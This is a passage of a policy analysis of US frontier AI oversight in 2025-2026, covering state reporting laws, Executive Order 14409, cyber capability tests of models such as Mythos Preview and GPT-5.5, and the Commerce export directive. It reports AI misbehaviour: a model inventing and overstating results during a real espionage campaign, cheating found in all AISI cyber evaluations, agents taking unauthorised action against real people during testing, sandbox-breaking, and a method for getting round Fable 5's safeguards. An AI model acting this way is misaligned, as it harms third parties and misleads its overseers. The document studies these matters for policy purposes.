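
An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The administration needs Congress to act, a court to strike the law down, or an agency to override it with a rule made under power from Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, according to the National Law Review, and Illinois went ahead the following summer.

The order argues that separate rules in 50 states make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states are regulating business beyond their borders. Levi and colleagues, at the law firm Skadden, likewise describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. Conflicting rules are a real risk in AI regulation generally, but these three laws are a poor example of it. Few start-ups can afford a training run above 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The laws' main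 definitions also match, and a developer that reported every incident to all three states within 72 hours of suspecting it would meet all the normal deadlines.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the three states have in effect created a national standard, which is nearly the opposite of the patchwork argument. That would save companies trouble as long as the states stay aligned, but New York can add reporting requirements by regulation, and California must reconsider its definitions every year. California and Illinois accept the case for a single rulebook within their own borders, since both prevent cities and counties from regulating frontier models separately.

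The complaint about borders has some merit because a company can't easily build one model for Illinois and another for Indiana. But the Supreme Court weakened such arguments in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California law that restricts pork sales, including pork from out-of-state farms. The free speech argument probably applies better to the reports that developers must publish than to confidential incident reports, which resemble what companies already file with regulators in other industries.

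Supporters of the state laws reply that there is no federal law to replace them. When Pritzker signed the Illinois Act, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Springfield Business Journal. He blamed special interests that profit from a lack of regulation. Overriding the state laws without a replacement would have left the United States with no law written to make developers report even a catastrophic attack by one of their models.

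All three states also let officials designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, and developers can then comply by following it. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it included equivalent audits.

A bipartisan House draft from 2026, the Great American AI Act, would provide a federal replacement and bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's definition of a frontier model also covers only models above 10^26 operations, so the model in the example would still go unreported in the United States.

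## November 2025 to late 2026: evidence of stronger capabilities

Until late 2025, most of the public evidence on AI and hacking came from exercises. An early exception was Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes how a group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against real organisations. Over the following year, testers also began to rely on simulated networks and flaws in real software because the best models were solving nearly all of the older exercises.

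### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for flaws to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from searching to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the model took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

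The model often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its output, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, so the model helped more by doing work quickly than by supplying new techniques.

Some outside security researchers doubted at the time that the model had been as independent as Anthropic described. They had little to check, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could have looked for on their own networks. Anthropic estimated the model's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of its requests, but conventional hacking software also works much faster than a person. Anthropic could also see only the activity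 that went through Claude, so its estimate may miss work that the attackers did elsewhere. The percentage is probably the weakest part of the account. The claim that a model took part in several stages of real intrusions is more believable, though the evidence for that also comes only from Anthropic.

The state reporting laws would have been hard to apply to the campaign because people approved each major step. Even a similar campaign that caused more than $1 billion in damage might fall outside the laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic notified the authorities although no law required it to.

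### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organisations. Under Project Glasswing, these organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its models, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The partners included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the internet company Cloudflare.

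Governments wanted independent verification of Anthropic's claims, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. UK AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and had run the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with older ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete one of the institute's simulated intrusions from start to finish.

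OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the recent gains were not limited to one model family. UK AISI later described the two models' results as among the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing, and said they had prompted international warnings. If Mythos Preview alone had improved, Anthropic could have controlled access to the new abilities for a while by restricting one product. Because two companies reached a similar level within weeks, governments had to expect more models to follow.

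### Cyber ranges

UK AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Model | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|
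| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | No complete run; 16 steps on average |
| Mythos Preview, early version (closed) | 3 complete runs in 10; 22 steps on average |
| Mythos Preview, later version (closed) | 6 complete runs in 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 3 complete runs in 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 steps on average |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 complete run in 10; 17 steps on average |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. The range for six in ten is about 26% to 88%, so the two ranges overlap considerably. The average number of steps completed is more informative for weaker models, because it distinguishes a model that stops at step 5 from one that stops at step 30.

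UK AISI's pre-release tests of Mythos Preview used an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. According to Epoch AI, the Glasswing partners received a stronger version. A newer checkpoint tested by the institute became the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The early checkpoint had failed every time, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. An official who relied only on the pre-release tests would have underestimated the model that the partners were using. A threshold based on tests therefore needs a rule about which version to test and when to test again.

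These ranges are easier than most real targets. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

### Time horizons and trends

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. Researchers test the model on many tasks of different lengths, fit a curve to its success rates, and use the curve to find the length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses 80%, which gives a shorter horizon than 50% because models tend to be more reliable on short tasks.

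UK AISI's tasks for this purpose are self-contained exercises. The institute timed human experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. To compare new models with old ones, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the limit for the ranges. Under these conditions, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

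In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon would grow about 2.8 times in a year at the slower rate, to about 45 minutes, and about 5.9 times at the faster rate, to about 94 minutes.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by so much that the tests could barely measure their abilities. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. The institute cannot work out the task length at which these models start to fail because they hardly ever failed.

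Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. It then compared each new model with the trend since early 2025.

| Measure | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's 80% cyber horizon, since late 2024 | Doubled every 4.7 months | 4.1 to 5.0 months if any one model is left out |
| The same horizon for general software tasks, from data by the research group METR | Doubled every 4.2 months | 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included |
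| Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index | About 7 months ahead of trend | 3 to 13 months (90% interval) |
| GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index | About 3 months ahead of trend | 1 to 5 months (90% interval) |

The figures of 4.1 and 5.0 months understate the uncertainty because they show only how much the estimate depends on any single model. They don't account for errors in the human task times or for the small number of long tasks. AISI also says it is unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. Cyber and software tests run by different groups all show rapid growth, so it is much clearer that capabilities are rising than how fast.

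### Exploiting flaws in real software

Two newer benchmarks use flaws found in real programs instead of the planted flaws in exercises, which are often designed to have a neat solution. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench has 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs scripts. The model receives a description of each flaw and tries to build an exploit with the usual protections on. It earns credit for each of 16 stages it reaches, up to running any code it chooses.

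ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, but standard protections are turned off and only full success counts. Its developers estimate that full success is possible on only 60 to 70% of the flaws, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. A model that exploited 292 flaws would score 33% by the raw count but 50% after correction. Lawmakers who wrote a percentage score into a statute would have to specify whether it was raw or corrected.

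Both benchmarks report the share of tasks or stages a model completed but don't compare the model with human experts, so a score doesn't measure how many hours of skilled work the model could save an attacker. The benchmarks are valuable because they use software that people actually run, and because the best models in mid-2026 still had room to improve.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits. Earlier models had rarely produced exploits that let an attacker run arbitrary code, but Mythos Preview often did. CyScenarioBench is a private benchmark in which a model must complete a whole operation. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5, completed 36.7% in June. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

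Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks and thinks its hacking skill probably comes from general improvement. Opus 5 still surpassed the earlier Opus 4.8, although it remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. A reporting rule that covered only models specifically trained for hacking would therefore miss models like Opus 5.

### Finding flaws in real software

The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret than the evidence on exploitation. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the best models had almost reached the maximum score on every available benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The monthly number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

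The increase coincided with Mythos Preview, but also with a sharp rise in spending on searches. Anthropic's credits paid for a lot of scanning, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. The comparisons with small models suggested that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

Glasswing partners were mostly positive. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. These companies had early access, and their reports don't include a comparison with older models on an equal budget.

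Mythos Preview had a more modest result on curl, a widely audited code library, where it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the AI tools the project had used before. This may be because those tools had already found most of the flaws, so curl tests what the model adds for very careful defenders, who are a small minority.

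Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and more accurate identification of which flaws mattered. These advantages save people a lot of time, though they are less dramatic than finding flaws that no other model could. A model that can build a working exploit can also confirm that a suspected flaw is real, so progress in exploitation makes discovery more useful to attackers and defenders.

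### The latest closed models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block high-risk cyber requests, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an Anthropic test in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 flaws that others had already published, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results in scans of Firefox, even though each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs.

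Contamination is a concern with a rediscovery test, because the model may remember the published flaw. In a separate test of secure coding, the security firm Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the published repair, according to the firm's *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. OpenAI suspected the same problem when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on an exploit benchmark, and the score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may have been harder, which could explain some of the drop, but it is large enough to make any score on old flaws doubtful. This concern applies less to Mozilla's experience because nobody had published the bugs it was looking for.

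Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides an outside view of OpenAI's model. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, compared it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI rated Astra Critical after the model developed exploits for a hardened browser and operating system. Both findings could be correct if the targets differed or the testers meant different things by "hardened". A legal threshold that used the term would need to define it.

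Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). This was the first time the institute had missed such tests of an Anthropic model. British officials would therefore have had to rely more on the company's own tests. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on cyber tasks in those tests.

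### Open-weight models

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20.

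Kimi K3 was closer on the simulated corporate network, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models. Its one complete run came about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. One success in ten attempts is much less useful to an attacker than six or seven, but UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

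CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which agrees with the low end of the four- to seven-month gap that UK AISI measured between closed and open models. The four-month figure came from 70 short exercises with five attempts at each, and the seven-month figure came from the ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that these gaps do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

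In the same tests, at the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models' capabilities because it did not try to adapt its set-up to them.

### Defenders, detection and computing budgets

Live defenders could lower these scores considerably. Suppose a model completes a 32-step range in 60% of attempts, and each step in a real network carries a 5% chance that a defender notices and stops the attack. The chance of getting through all 32 steps undetected is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so the model would succeed in only about 12% of attempts. If the risk of detection were 1% per step, it would succeed in about 43%. Officials can estimate the completion rate from the ranges, but not the risk of detection.

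In Irregular's tests, Astra hardly improved on its predecessor in evasion, though it reached 100% in the other two categories. Avoiding detection may therefore be a remaining weakness, but one category in one company's tests is not enough to be confident. UK AISI is developing ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which should provide better evidence.

Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expects it would have done better with more. AISI has also found that raising token limits changes how quickly the best models seem to improve. A well-funded attacker may spend far more than an evaluator does.

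Scores can also include successes that the testers did not intend. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Officials can learn little about real attacks from a shortcut that works only because of a mistake in the test, but an unexpected route through a network might also work for an attacker. Someone has to read the record of each attempt to tell the difference. Testing can also be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation.

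### Defenders' own use of the models

Only one of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's index explicitly measures defence. It gives models threat reports and scores the detection rules they write. Offensive tests are easier to score because a program can check whether an exploit works. With so few defensive tests, officials know much more about how models help attackers than about how they help defenders.

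UK AISI tested defensive use by having its engineers ask several leading models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform. AISI reports that every model found something worth fixing. An intruder could exploit one of the weaknesses only by combining five separate steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The engineers were skilled and had full access to their own systems, so the exercise is weaker evidence of what a small business with no security staff could achieve.

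Finding a flaw helps defenders only after someone fixes it and users install the fix. Epoch AI expects that if capabilities like Mythos's became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Tests of the model cannot measure how quickly organisations will do so.

### The PHP flaws and the step from capability to harm

Sceptics of the warnings about Mythos Preview pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks and was released without causing a cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI answers that some of those comparisons used the early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks too easy to separate the two models. This explains the similar scores, but the sceptics are right that high scores alone do not show how much harm will follow.

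Details of the PHP flaws that Calif and Google found with AI reportedly leaked before the fixes came out on October 21. Some attackers tried to exploit the flaws, but nobody had reported mass exploitation by late October.

These discoveries would have counted as clear successes in a capability test, but their consequences also depended on how much time and warning defenders had. Defenders had about two months to prepare a fix for the critical flaw, and official warnings gave organisations a chance to take exposed systems offline. Officials relying on a reporting rule based on test scores would have learned that models could find such flaws, but not that there was one in PHP.

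The lack of reported mass attacks is only weak evidence that the danger was low. A few days is a short time to detect intrusions, and any website that had not installed the patches was still exposed. One case is also not enough to tell how much the emergency measures helped and how much attackers struggled to turn the leaked details into reliable attacks.

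## June to August 2026: a classified capability threshold

On June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Concern about the cyber risks of Anthropic's models prompted the order, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Executive Order 14110 had used training compute to decide which developers must report. The new order instead uses a classified threshold for tested hacking ability, and it does not require any developer to report.

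### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until August 1, to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. Defense was to act through the NSA and Homeland Security through CISA.

Officials use the benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Defense officials. In the Federal Register, that phrase comes right after the mention of the threshold, so it could refer only to setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)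 takes it to include deciding whether each model meets the threshold as well.

The order does not mention CAISI. Its parent agency, NIST, had a consulting role in designing the scheme, but the NSA's director is not required to consult it about the determination. President Biden's 2024 memorandum had divided the work more evenly, with CAISI's predecessor leading unclassified tests and the NSA running classified ones.

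The order contains no compute figure, test score or list of tests, so a developer planning a training run cannot tell from it whether the finished model will be covered. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so even exceptional skill at designing pathogens would not by itself cause a model to be covered.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model
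- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure

The period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give partners a model on October 1, officials could get it as early as September 1.

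Developers break no rule if they never contact the government. Those that take part do not have to announce planned training runs, hand over their own test results or report incidents. The order also does not set out what officials may do if a model alarms them. Under subsection (c), the section cannot be read to authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

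These assurances give developers limited protection. The order's general provisions give no one the right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 40 days. The provisions also preserve all agency powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### Why the May draft's 90 days became 30

The White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony. It cancelled the event after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and others, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the US lead over China. The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access. Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing, although some officials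 had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines.

Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying releases. According to Global Government Forum, he also said officials would review only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not incremental versions of existing ones. The order's text contains no such limit, and applying one would be risky because versions of the same model can differ substantially in capability. The later version of Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated corporate network twice as often as the early version.

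For the October 1 release, a 90-day window would have opened on July 3. Officials would have had more time to run slow tests and repeat them on newer versions. But the trusted partners, who are meant under the order to use the model to repair their systems before attackers have anything similar, would have been waiting too. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones, so three months of official testing could have used up a large part of the defenders' head start.

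Early critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the order's "voluntarism" was a fiction and that open-ended orders give officials more ways to control how companies develop AI. Events over the next ten days fitted Thierer's view better, though the government's power came from a different law.

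### The export directive of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Like the later 5.2 versions, they shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. The classified threshold did not exist yet, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total probing Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

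At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic could not screen out only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available. A US official confirmed the next day that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

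The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers that described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick warned in a letter of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters). A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerability, which the official said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

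Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It said that the flaws Fable 5 had found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in later tests, all eight of the other models it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the Amazon report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

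Anthropic argued more broadly that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around. If one narrow failure were enough to recall a model, it said, nearly all new frontier releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

If the comparison with other models is accurate, it is strong evidence that shutting down Fable 5 took little away from attackers. Anthropic made the comparison and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, and the government published no technical evidence against the comparison. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The comparison does less to address the fear that foreign intelligence services might find a more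 serious way past the safeguards and keep it secret.

A capability threshold would not have settled this dispute. Both sides accepted that the underlying model was very good at hacking but disagreed about whether its safeguards were good enough for the public version. The order's benchmarks measure capability, and section 3 does not require anyone to measure safeguards.

### The legal basis

Commerce did not publish its letter, so lawyers at first had to guess which legal power it had used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. Under the Act, Commerce can use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment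 to China.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and it took this form, according to the Harvard Law Review. Commerce cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which covers exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from specified countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support for a finding of risk. But Commerce applied a rule about particular countries to every foreign person, so a nurse in Canada needed the same licence as a Chinese military analyst.

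It was also unclear whether using Fable 5 counted as an export. Export law traditionally covers transfers of technology, and a customer who uses the model never receives its weights. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as an unprecedented extension of those laws to the mere use of a model.

On June 18, members of the House of Representatives asked Commerce what evidence supported the finding of unacceptable risk. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that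 the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. His answer is easier to defend if Commerce's letter was only a notice to one company about a foreign military risk than if it in effect put a new class of technology under control.

### How access returned

On June 26, Commerce allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Bove puts the group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

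Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new automated filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to deal with security risks, work with officials on its current and later models, and tell the government about any malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

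The promise to report malicious activity is close to an incident-reporting obligation. It applies regardless of compute or benchmark scores, and it seems broader than the state laws because it does not depend on deaths or a billion dollars in damage. But it binds only one company, Congress did not vote on it, and Commerce enforces it through the threat of another shutdown.

Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards. It would notify them of significant misuse or new ways to bypass those safeguards, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 had told the Treasury to set up. The voluntary framework had become hard for Anthropic to refuse a month before officials finished writing it.

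The company also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the failure takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored low on at least the first of these. A government could use such a scale to decide when to intervene, but if developers write the scale for themselves, outsiders would need to check it.

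That month, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by contrast, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. Other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing a request might bring a binding order. The partial shutdowns also worried governments abroad, and some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch".

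### The framework completed in August

Officials and companies negotiated the details of the order's framework over the summer. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes talks about benchmarks, timelines and who could access new models. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reports that at the end of July it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary.

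The White House said on Monday, August 3, that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Its voluntary tests measure the offensive cyber capabilities of advanced models before they reach the wider public (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and that a staff-level meeting was due the next day.

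| Part of the scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| Text of Executive Order 14409 | Public |
| The framework for developers | Unclassified, but still unpublished on September 10 |
| Benchmarks | Classified |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Classified |
| Companies taking part | Undisclosed |

In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). This goes beyond the order, whose 30-day access applies only to covered frontier models. Wider access makes some sense, because the NSA cannot find out which models cross its threshold by testing only those that have already crossed it. A broad first filter based on compute, as Heim and Koessler recommend, would be another way to choose which models to test.

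### Since August

Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies over the undisclosed framework and criticism from the group Protect Democracy. A coalition of groups from the left and the right also called for its release, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released it.

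President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, on October 4, according to the Washington Examiner. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), a December 6 report, says the choice of Clayton "almost certainly" reflects the NSA's hidden role in AI safety, because the director of national intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies. This is the reporter's inference, and the article describes no powers of the task force over model releases.

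VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes slows them. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but doesn't name any. He also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared that China might steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

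On December 8, Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause research into encryption. Because the models are unnamed and the accounts conflict, outsiders cannot tell how often the government has held back a release, or whether a company could have refused. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed some of their progress, however, announcing on December 5 that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat.

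If VandeHei is right about the request to pause, that request went well beyond section 3 of the order, which provides for officials to look at a model shortly before partners receive it. A request to stop a line of research comes much earlier, and no benchmark score would trigger it.

### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch an error. If the NSA's testers used a weak harness, for example, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the developer would have little reason to complain.

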